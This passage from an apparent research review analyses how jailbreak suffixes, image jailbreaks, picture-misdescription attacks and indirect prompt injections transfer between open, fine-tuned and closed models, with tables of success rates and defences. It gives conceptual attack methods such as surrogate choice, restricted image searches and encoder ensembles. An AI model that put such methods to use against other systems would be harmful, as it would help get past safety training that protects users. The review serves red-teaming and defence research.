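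They then built a stronger attack that favours prompts with these signs of durability. It succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of requests, depending on the base model, and beat GCG run directly on the descendants in all eight cases. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, about 80% of the attacks that worked on the base model also worked on an average descendant. The test somewhat favoured the attack, because they developed it on their own fine-tuned copies, trained with much the same settings as the targets. But changing the number of training passes or the learning rate made little difference. The attack also succeeded 52% to 64% of the time on lightly adapted 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

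Adding RLHF after fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate slightly, by 5 to 13 percentage points depending on the model.

Sharing a base model mattered less with this stronger attack. Attacks built on a different base model from the target's often still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and attacks from Qwen-7B worked better on models derived from DeepSeek than on those derived from Qwen. Shared weights help an attacker most when the attack is fragile, since a sturdier attack seems to rely more on weaknesses that many models have.

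Tan and colleagues call their starting models "pretrained", but all eight had already been through safety training. The models derived from them therefore inherited both a general way of processing language and a particular way of refusing, and the experiment can't show which of these matters for transfer. A company that starts from a model without safety training and adds its own might inherit fewer of the same weaknesses.

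### Protecting a fine-tuned model

Tan and colleagues tested several existing defences against their stronger attack on the descendants of four models. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 67.2% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 69.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 67.2% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 64.8% | 73.6% | 86.0% | 62.2% |
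| Refusal examples in fine-tuning | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.4% | 51.6% |
| Training to notice harmful intent | 58.8% | 60.6% | 71.8% | 47.4% |
| Circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful internal states | 54.6% | 61.6% | 66.8% | 52.0% |
| The researchers' own defence | 18.2% | 28.0% | 31.2% | 23.4% |

The text filter did nothing because these prompts read like fairly natural language. The researchers' own defence, PGP-Guard, rearranges the starting model's weights in a secret way before fine-tuning, without changing the model's answers. Part of the rearrangement shuffles the units inside a layer. If $P$ is the shuffle and $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, then

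$$W_2P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x),$$

so the output is the same for every input. The defence also rescales weights inside the attention layers in ways that cancel out.

The reason this works isn't obvious. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged model gives the same answers as the public one, so the same attacks must succeed on it. Any protection must therefore come from fine-tuning changing the two models differently. Shuffling alone shouldn't cause that, because standard training methods would produce the same model with its units in a different order. Rescaling could, because it changes the size of each training step relative to the weights. Testing shuffling and rescaling separately would help settle this. Tan and colleagues did test an attacker who guesses the secret rearrangement at random. The best of ten guesses gave a success rate of 29.9%, averaged over three starting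 models.

### Closed models and open models from the same developer

A company's open and closed models may share data and training methods without sharing weights. Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, tested whether such an open model makes a good surrogate. They used altered images to attack four closed models that accept both images and text, and chose an open surrogate for each. In one version they trained the attack on each surrogate independently, and in the other they trained the four attacks together so that each specialised in the requests it handled best.

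| Closed target | Open surrogate | Independent attacks | Specialised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen2-VL-7B | 43.6% | 51.2% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | GLM-4V-9B | 52.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 3 | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o | MiniGPT-4-13B | 47.7% | 55.2% |

The surrogates for the Qwen, GLM and Gemini models come from the same developers as their targets. MiniGPT-4 is not an OpenAI model, despite its name. The researchers chose it because earlier work had used it as a surrogate for GPT-4o.

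Xiang and colleagues report that attacks transferred better between models from the same developer than between randomly paired models, which supports the idea that a shared developer helps. But they give no figures for the random pairs, so the advantage could be large or trivial. Their main results don't show an obvious benefit. The specialised attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time on average for the three same-developer pairs, slightly less than the 55.2% for MiniGPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have different developers.

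These rates are hard to interpret because they also depend on how vulnerable each target is. The independent attack worked on 38.5% of requests to the open Qwen model the researchers trained it on, but on 43.6% of requests to the larger closed Qwen model, which may have been easier to attack. A fair test would use every surrogate against every target and report how often each target complies without an attack.

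The same paper gives indirect evidence that related models tend to fail on the same requests. GCG, run separately on four models from different families, succeeded against at least one of them on 75.0% of requests, compared with about 82% if its successes on each model had been independent. For four Llama models, the figure was 39.3%, compared with about 57% under independence. The larger shortfall indicates that failures overlapped more among the Llama models than among the unrelated ones.

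The researchers made a new attack for each model, so this was not a transfer test. Still, it suggests how a developer's methods could leave several models weak on the same topics even when the same attack string rarely works on more than one of them. This would help reconcile the failed transfers between Llama models with the substantial transfer that Hofer and colleagues found within the Qwen3 family.

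### Did Vicuna's training on ChatGPT matter?

Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers is a plausible reason why the 2023 suffixes worked on GPT-3.5, but several other explanations fit the same result.

GPT-3.5 may simply have been easy to attack. Models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. When Ball and colleagues tried suffixes on new requests to the same model, the suffixes worked on many prompts for Qwen and far fewer for Llama 3.2. Vicuna may also have been an unusually good model to run GCG on, because GCG readily finds strong attacks against it. Or the two models may have shared weaknesses from similar web text or from learning to follow instructions.

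*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) describes an improved search that made suffixes found on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B transfer better to GPT-3.5. Neither model is known to be an imitation of ChatGPT, as Vicuna is. If such suffixes work on GPT-3.5, a surrogate doesn't need to have learned from ChatGPT for its attacks to transfer, although that could still help.

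The 2023 researchers also made a suffix on Llama models that had been trained on Claude's answers, and it had a higher average success rate than their other suffixes. That average covered several targets, so it doesn't show whether the suffix worked especially well on Claude.

In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the effect of a target's answers. Their attack used Vicuna-7B to choose promising changes to a suffix, then queried the target to pick the best. In one version, they also fine-tuned Vicuna on the target's replies during the attack. They tested 50 harmful requests and judged the replies by hand.

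| Target | Ordinary Vicuna | Vicuna fine-tuned on the target's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | 70% | 74% |
| Llama-2-7B | 48% | 42% |

With 50 requests, these differences amount to only two or three successes each. Fine-tuning also made all three targets less likely to produce the exact opening the attack aimed for. The attack could query the target up to 25,000 times per request, which could make up for a poor surrogate. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a finished suffix would transfer.

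Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison without Vicuna is more informative about shared weights. When they replaced Vicuna's guidance with random changes, success on Llama-2-7B fell from 48% to 26%. Vicuna evidently helped the attack on Llama 2, but this version of Vicuna was itself built on the base Llama 2 model. They didn't test the random version on GPT-3.5, whose only known special link to Vicuna was through Vicuna's training data.

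### What a student can learn from a teacher's answers

A student model can copy its teacher's flaw if the training data reveals that flaw. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers trained a small text model to write "tha" instead of "the". Its students picked up the same error, more strongly when their training gave more weight to the teacher's predictions. That error would show up constantly in ordinary text, unlike a weakness to a strange string of tokens.

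Work on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, suggests that rare flaws usually don't pass from a teacher model to its students. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors mostly did not transfer, probably because their triggers hardly ever appeared in the training data. Backdoors did transfer when the researchers designed triggers around text that the data was likely to contain.

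Vicuna learned from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which would rarely have contained anything like a GCG suffix, so it probably didn't copy a specific response to such strings. It could still have learned ChatGPT's style of refusing, or the cues that distinguish requests it should answer from those it should refuse. Angell and colleagues found that training on a target's harmless answers improved transfer, which is consistent with Vicuna having learned these more general behaviors.

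To isolate the effect, researchers could train two copies of the same raw model, one on ChatGPT's answers and one on Claude's, with the same questions and the same amount of refusal training. They would then run GCG equally hard on both students, many times over, and test every suffix on both teachers. If $T_{s,t}$ is the success rate of attacks made on student $s$ against teacher $t$, the quantity of interest is

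$$D = (T_{\text{GPT},\text{GPT}} - T_{\text{GPT},\text{Claude}}) - (T_{\text{Claude},\text{GPT}} - T_{\text{Claude},\text{Claude}}).$$

Suppose attacks from the ChatGPT student succeed 40% of the time on ChatGPT and 20% on Claude. If attacks from the Claude student succeed at the same two rates, $D$ is zero, and the gap only reflects that ChatGPT is easier to attack. If they instead succeed 30% of the time on each teacher, $D$ is 20 percentage points, which would be evidence that students inherit weaknesses from their own teachers. A third student trained on human-written answers would show how much transfer occurs without a teacher.

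Sitawarin and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers commonly trained open models on the outputs of larger proprietary ones, partly because it was cheap, and that collections of conversations with proprietary models were publicly available. If the open models inherit the proprietary models' weaknesses, attackers can use them as partial copies without having to train their own.

### Open siblings of frontier models

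OpenAI and Google both release open-weight models alongside their closed ones, and Google says its open Gemma models come from the same research and technology as Gemini. That shared origin could make Gemini easier to attack through Gemma, but the Gemma-Gemini pair had the lowest success rate of the four pairs in Xiang and colleagues' test. The test paired Gemma 3 with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the two models were not closely related.

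For OpenAI, the closest evidence is the earlier test in which conversations developed on gpt-oss-120B worked well on both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. If a shared developer were the main reason the attacks transferred, they should have worked less well on Gemini.

Neither test shows whether releasing an open sibling exposes a closed model to more attacks. Testing that would require preparing attacks with equal effort on gpt-oss and on a similarly capable open model from another company, then comparing their success on the same OpenAI target. Companies that build private products directly on open weights have a clearer reason to worry, because Tan and colleagues' attacks needed only the starting model. Some companies announce which model they used, and Tan and colleagues cite work in which researchers identified the starting model with over 90% accuracy by querying the product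 alone.

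## Whether attacks through images transfer as text attacks do

Many chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, so attackers can use either. A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called the connector converts those into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text, and the language model processes these vectors together with the user's words.

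In 2024, two groups of researchers found that images that jailbreak one vision-language model hardly ever jailbreak others. By contrast, altered images often transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between some chatbots. Images still look like the easier route for an attacker in one respect, since gradients guide the search better for pixels than for text.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

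Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open-weight models, including 18 they built themselves. The models combined several image encoders with language models from families such as Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, so the researchers could check whether attacks transferred better between models that shared a component. For each attack, they optimised a single image to make the surrogate give harmful answers to many different requests. They then tried the image on other models and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the replies were.

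Images optimised individually on 30 of the models all jailbroke the model they were made for within 500 steps. They had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Images optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, about as quickly as an image made for one, but failed on every model outside the group.

The researchers then tested four very closely related models that had started from identical weights, three of which had received extra training data. An image made on the fourth model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the fourth model itself. Images also transferred partially to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded as training continued. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above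 the 30% without an attack.

Image jailbreaks didn't transfer at all to one closely related model. It had the same starting weights, but its developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. Even with eight closely related surrogates, the attack didn't produce an image that worked on this model, although the same approach transferred almost completely to the other related models. This suggests that the connector strongly influences whether an image jailbreak transfers.

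Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that image attacks transfer poorly because an image gives the attacker too much freedom. There are roughly $10^{100}$ possible 20-token suffixes, but about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used. With that many options, a search can succeed against eight surrogate models without finding a weakness that other models share. This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial images with about 150,000 pixel values transferred well between ImageNet classifiers.

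Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a paper by Niu and colleagues that had reported successful transfer. Niu and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success and didn't report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the target models a published example request with no image, it wrote almost the same harmful article. They concluded only that they had failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, not that such jailbreaks were impossible.

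### Text and images on Chameleon

The other negative result came from a different type of model, Meta's Chameleon. It converts each picture into 1,024 tokens and processes them like text tokens, with no connector between a separate encoder and a language model. Gradients can't pass through the conversion to tokens, so Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, trained a small network to approximate it during the search.

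The best adversarial images jailbroke the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on 72.5% of 80 test requests, but none of them worked on the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a different design, the images raised the success rate from 8.8% without an attack to 10.0%, or one extra request. The best of three GCG text suffixes made on the same surrogate raised LLaVA-1.6's rate to 41.3%.

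The comparison is hard to interpret, partly because the 72.5% was measured with the approximating network still in place. In a related test, restoring the normal conversion cut the success rate of one type of image on its own surrogate from 70.0% to 0%, and that of another type from 71.3% to 47.5%. Images that fail on their own model under normal conditions provide little evidence about transfer, so only the second type is useful here. Text attacks also did poorly within the family, with success rates of 2.5% to 6.3% on the larger Chameleon. The advantage of text therefore depends on the LLaVA results, where the other two suffixes reached only 21.3% and 7.5%.

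### Shared inputs and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which Schaeffer also coauthored, offers an explanation for these failures. It distinguishes attacks on the input that models share from attacks on a model's internal representation, and begins with an artificial example.

Suppose network A turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

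$$f_A(x) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

The list of weights, $w$, is called the readout. Network B holds the same information in a different form. Its representation is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and its readout is $Q^{\top}w$. The two differences cancel, so both networks give the same output:

$$f_B(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot(QQ^{-1}\phi(x)) = f_A(x).$$

The two networks give the same output on every input, so an attacker who changes the input to $x+\delta$ changes both outputs by the same amount, and the attack transfers perfectly.

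Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $d$ to the representation instead. Network A's output changes by $w\cdot d$, while network B's changes by

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot d = w\cdot(Qd).$$

The changes match for every $d$ only if $Q^{\top}w=w$, which means both networks have the same readout. For example, if A's output is the first of its two internal numbers and B's is the second, adding 1 to the first number in each network raises A's output by 1 but doesn't change B's.

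To see how much of an attack would survive by chance, let $Q$ be a random rotation. The most effective change to A's representation points along $w$, and the share of its effect that carries over to B is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. A random direction in $H$ dimensions is usually almost at right angles to any fixed direction. The squares of its $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/H$, and the average size of $R$ is about

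$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For $H=4096$, as in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is 1.2%. Half the time, even this small effect pushes B's output the wrong way. The average shrinks only slowly as $H$ grows, but the chance of strong transfer shrinks exponentially:

$$\Pr(|R|\ge t) \le 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}.$$

With $H=4096$, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

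Real networks don't compute identical functions, and their representations may differ by more than a rotation. The example also differs from image jailbreaks because a picture is an input. If two vision-language models gave the same output for every combination of picture and text, an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly too. The explanation therefore also has to assume that a picture acts on the language model like a direct change to its internal numbers. This is plausible because each model's connector turns the same picture into different vectors, but the algebra doesn't prove it.

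### Testing the explanation

The researchers first trained ten image classifiers that shared the ResNet-18 architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. They searched for a single alteration that would make a network classify pictures from one class as another chosen class. Pixel alterations worked about as well or slightly less well on the other networks. Alterations to internal layers mostly failed to transfer, although some at the first layer did, perhaps because the networks had diverged less there. Targeted attacks had almost never transferred from a single ImageNet network, but these classifiers were much more alike and had only ten classes.

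For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors fed directly into the model in place of words. They optimised 80 such vectors on each of eight models and tested them on others with the same vector length. Almost none transferred, though some attacks were weak even on the model they were optimised on. But soft prompts transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model that had received different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning.

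The similarity scores are consistent with the algebra. The average cosine between two models' internal vectors was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how inputs relate to each other inside each model and is unaffected by rotations. These pairs may therefore organise information similarly but along different directions, as networks A and B do. Angell and colleagues' neighbour measure is also unaffected by rotations, so a high score on it wouldn't guarantee that a soft prompt transfers.

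The researchers then used GCG to attack pairs of vision-language models from a set of 16 and tested each suffix on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to models with the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. The models received no images, so this was a test of their language models. The results show that text attacks can transfer between models on which image jailbreaks had failed, but the wide range fits the view that text transfer is unreliable.

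To test the connector's role more directly, the researchers bypassed it in a final experiment and optimised the vectors that the language model would normally receive from a picture. These attacks did transfer to other vision-language models. Together with the earlier failure on the model whose connector had been trained separately, this is good evidence that differences between connectors block image jailbreaks.

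Chameleon is harder to explain this way because it has no connector and processes images and text the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* suggests that the two Chameleon models also represent images differently, but the researchers didn't test this.

### An image jailbreak that did transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues later used one surrogate model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, to make an image that worked on several other models (*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, 2026). They restricted the kinds of image the search could produce and aimed for the general meaning of a harmful answer instead of its exact words. The attack also adds some text to each request, so the image's effect is the full attack's success rate minus the rate for the text alone. The table gives success rates on AdvBench.

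| Target | No attack | Text alone | With unrestricted image | With restricted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |

Adding the image made a large difference on three of the four models, including GLM, which comes from another developer, but added almost nothing to the text on LLaVA. The unrestricted images transferred much less well, which supports the idea that earlier attacks failed partly because the search was too unconstrained.

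The restricted search also produced shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues think these transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. If so, the attack avoids the problem of different connectors by using patterns that all the models have learned to recognise. In tests with two surrogates and three targets from the Qwen family, the attack also transferred better from the larger surrogate and to smaller targets.

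The results on closed models were weaker. The average success rate on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20.0% without an attack to 32.3% with one. These are small models, and the researchers left out the most harmful requests. They also didn't report a text-only rate for these models, so the image's share of the increase is unknown. Xiang and colleagues' altured images had higher success rates on four closed models, but they didn't report a rate without an attack for comparison.

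### Making a closed model misdescribe a picture

Image attacks have been much more successful at making closed models describe a picture wrongly. The attacker takes a source picture, such as a photograph of a street, and tries to alter it so slightly that a person still sees the street but the model describes a chosen target picture, such as a photograph of a dog.

The surrogates are usually versions of CLIP, an open-weight image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. If $f_j$ is the $j$-th encoder, the attacker looks for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

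$$\sum_j W_j\,\mathcal{L}_j\big(f_j(x'),\,f_j(x_{\text{target}})\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert x'-x_{\text{source}}\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j$ measures how differently the encoder represents the two pictures, $W_j$ is the weight given to that encoder, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three CLIP encoders for their version, M-Attack, and reported success rates of 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. The attacked model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and a judge model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success. Under a stricter test, only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered pictures matched all the keywords people had chosen for the target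 picture.

Measured success rates depend heavily on the threshold for counting an attack as successful. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), M-Attack's success rates on closed models ranged from 2.1% to 22.4% with a threshold of 0.8, and from 0.2% to 6.4% with a threshold of 0.9. To meet either threshold, the model has to describe the altered picture almost exactly as it would describe the target.

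*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these attacks on newer models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures, a threshold of 0.5, and changes of at most about 6% of the brightness range. The paper's own method, FRA-Attack, concentrates on fine details that different encoders are likely to respond to and filters out parts of the gradient that seem peculiar to the surrogate. FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), matches both the whole picture and smaller regions. M-Attack-V2 refines M-Attack.

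| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 51.3% | 30.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| FRA-Attack with one surrogate | 6.0% | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Four older attacks, tested on 100 of the pairs, succeeded at most 1% of the time on these three models, so the judge was not counting every distorted picture as a success. The newer attack depends heavily on having several surrogates, whereas image jailbreaks optimised on eight surrogates still failed on other models. Extra surrogates help only if the attack can use something they share with the target.

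Encoders trained on captioned pictures all learn to recognise what a picture shows, and each connector has to pass that information on. An alteration that makes several encoders detect a dog therefore has a good chance of working on another model, even if its connector uses different vectors. This fits the distinction between shared inputs and private representations, because the attacker changes pixels and relies on what different encoders have learned about them. It also shows that the distinction isn't simply between text and images.

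An attack that makes a model misdescribe a picture has no refusal to overcome, because the language model works normally and reports the wrong information it receives. An image jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a request it was trained to refuse, and the images in the 2024 experiments had to do this for many different requests. The misdescription attacks make a new alteration for each pair of pictures, which is easier, so their success rates can't be used to estimate how often an image would get past a closed model's refusals.

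Models are about as easy to fool when they reason before answering. FRA-Attack fooled the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 on 46.1% of pictures and that of Claude Opus 4.6 on 74.0%, close to the rates without reasoning. Yuan and colleagues think the error happens before reasoning starts, so the model reasons from a false description. Claude's results suggest that resistance to text jailbreaks doesn't protect a model from misreading altered pictures. Anthropic's models were among the hardest targets for transferred text jailbreaks, but Claude Opus 4.6 misdescribed the altered pictures more often than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

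## Whether the robustness of the source model matters

How hard a source model is to attack seems to affect how well attacks on it transfer to other models. Attacks that work on a well-defended model tend to work on weaker models too, but attacks rarely transfer in the other direction. The best evidence comes from the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

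Gray Swan ran the contest, called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on the 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In each, the participant controlled a single piece of text that the agent would read, such as a product review or a code comment, and knew which harmful action to aim for. Participants saw the agent's response at once and could revise their text.

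Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models were the hardest to attack. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, so favouritism probably doesn't explain this result. They also asked companies to switch off any filters around their models, so the results are for the models alone.

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 original models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. Four of the 15 models can't process images, so they ran only 2,449 of the attacks on each of those. The table shows how the results depended on where the attacks came from.

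| Attacks that had worked on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

The 0% is rounded, so at most one of the 276 attacks from Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Qwen3 VL has 235 billion parameters, so the low transfer rate isn't due to a small source model.

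The overall transfer rate for each target averages over these differences. For Opus 4.5 it was 2.5%, or about 67 attacks. At least 22 of these must have come from the 44 that had already worked on it, so the rate for attacks from all the other models was at most about 1.7%.

Google's models improved considerably between versions. The same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly biased against the older model, because 344 of the attacks were included for having already worked on it. But even if all 344 worked on it again, its rate for the remaining attacks would be about 37%. Nobody in the contest had practised on Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% measures how well old attacks transfer, not how hard it would be to find new ones.

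### How much of the asymmetry is arithmetic

Some asymmetry would appear even if the models had no flaws in common. Suppose researchers try one pool of attacks on models A and B. The transfer rates in the two directions are

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}, \qquad T_{B\to A}=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(B)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of the pool that works on A. Dividing one by the other gives $P(B)/P(A)$. If 5% of the pool works on the weak model and 0.5% on the strong one, transfer from strong to weak is ten times as common as the reverse, whatever the two models share.

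A better test is whether the success rate on a single target depends on the source. If the models' failures were unrelated, attacks from every source would do equally well on that target, but on Sonnet 4.5, at least 44% of the attacks from Opus 4.5 worked, compared with 1% of those from Qwen. Sonnet and Opus are closely related, but at least 44% of the attacks from Opus also worked on Gemini 3 Pro, where only 16% of the whole set did. In this data, the source therefore matters more than the arithmetic and family similarity can explain.

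### Deeper weaknesses or a single scale

Dziemian and colleagues think an attack that gets past strong safety training has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Most models share that weakness, so the attack transfers. In their view, weak models also fall for simpler tricks that better-trained models have learned to ignore, so attacks that rely on those tricks are less likely to transfer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contributed to the analysis, reports the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, but that piece summarizes the same data and is not independent confirmation.

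A simpler explanation is that attack strength and model resistance lie on a single scale, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. An attack that works on the most resistant model would then also work on the rest.

Suppose there are 100 attacks and three models. Forty attacks work on nothing, 40 work only on the weak model, 15 work on the weak and medium models, and five work on all three. The transfer matrix would be:

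| Attacks that worked on | Number | Weak model | Medium model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60 | 100% | 33% | 8% |
| Medium model | 20 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Strong model | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This shows the same trend as the contest's matrix, even though no attack here exploits a special kind of weakness, so the trend alone can't establish that strong and weak models fail in different ways. The trend also fits Angell and colleagues' finding that an attack's strength on its source model predicts how well it transfers.

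The two accounts do make different predictions about attacks of equal strength. Researchers could take attacks from Opus and attacks from Qwen that succeed equally often on a set of reference models, then try both groups on new models. On a single scale, the two groups should do equally well. If attacks from Opus exploit something deeper, they should still do better. Researchers could also look for reversals, where one attack works on model A but not B and another works on B but not A. On a single scale, such reversals would happen only by chance, so researchers would have to run each attack many times, and Dziemian and colleagues ran each of theirs only once.

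### Evidence for and against a single scale

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested a version of the single-scale idea on chatbots. They used a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that places pupils and exam questions on one scale. For an attack of strength $a$ and a model of resistance $r$, it gives

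$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-r)}}.$$

An attack of strength 4 has a 50% chance of succeeding against a model of resistance 4 and a 98% chance against a model of resistance 0. An attack of strength 0 has a 2% chance against the model of resistance 4 and a 50% chance against the model of resistance 0.

The researchers had 79 models answer 2,622 test prompts, most of them harmful requests. They then used a new model's answers to a few prompts to predict its success rate on all of them. With five prompts, the Rasch prediction was off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Adding information about which other models gave similar answers reduced the error to 10.8 points. A single scale therefore captures much of the difference between models, but not all of it. The researchers predicted only each model's overall rate, not which attacks would work on it.

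Requests also seem to have a similar order of difficulty across models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) counted how many altered copies of each request it took to get a harmful answer. Rankings of the requests by difficulty typically had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between models. This agreement is substantial, but a request that is hard for one model may still be easy for another.

Which of two models is more robust can depend on the type of attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey that also ran its own tests, tried 13 jailbreak methods on ten models. On average, attacks succeeded much less often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) than on GPT-3.5 (59.2%). GPTFuzzer followed this order, succeeding on 1.0% of requests to Claude and 92.5% to GPT-3.5. CipherChat, which encodes the request, reversed it, succeeding on 42.5% for Claude and 9.5% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may have been worse at reading ciphers.

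In a milder example from the contest, most of the models were easier to hijack when using software tools than when operating a screen, but the opposite was true of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so differences in effort may have contributed.

A single scale is therefore too simple for attacks in general. It could still be a fair approximation for prompt injections written by people in ordinary language, the kind the contest collected. The explanation that attacks transfer by exploiting a common weakness is also partly compatible with a single scale, because exploiting such a weakness may be what makes an attack strong.

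### Weak points in the contest data

The most striking row of the matrix has the fewest attacks. With only 44 attacks, a 44% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 59%. The true uncertainty is larger because some attacks were near-copies.

The transfer analysis also labels each attack by the model it worked on, even if the participant developed it on another. A participant could find an attack that worked on Gemini, try it on several other models and eventually succeed on Opus. That success would count as an attack from Opus, even though the attack had already worked on Gemini. Attacks from the strongest model would then transfer well because people had tried them on weaker models first. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse may have inflated transfer. The contest's logs of earlier attempts could help show how often it happened, and assigning each participant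 to one model would prevent it.

Differences between scenarios are another possible cause. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and the rerun added at most four pilot scenarios. If those scenarios were easy, attacks on Opus would transfer well partly for that reason. Suppose attacks transfer 70% of the time in easy scenarios and 20% in hard ones. If a weak source model's attacks were split equally between easy and hard scenarios, they would transfer 45% of the time. A strong source model's attacks would transfer 70% of the time if they all came from easy scenarios, even if the attacks were no better.

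But scenario difficulty can't explain the whole effect. If Qwen's attacks were spread evenly over the scenarios, about a third of them would be in the ones where Opus failed. If those had worked on Sonnet as often as the attacks from Opus did, Qwen's overall rate on Sonnet would have been about 14%, not 1%. Comparing attacks within each scenario would show how much the scenario's difficulty matters.

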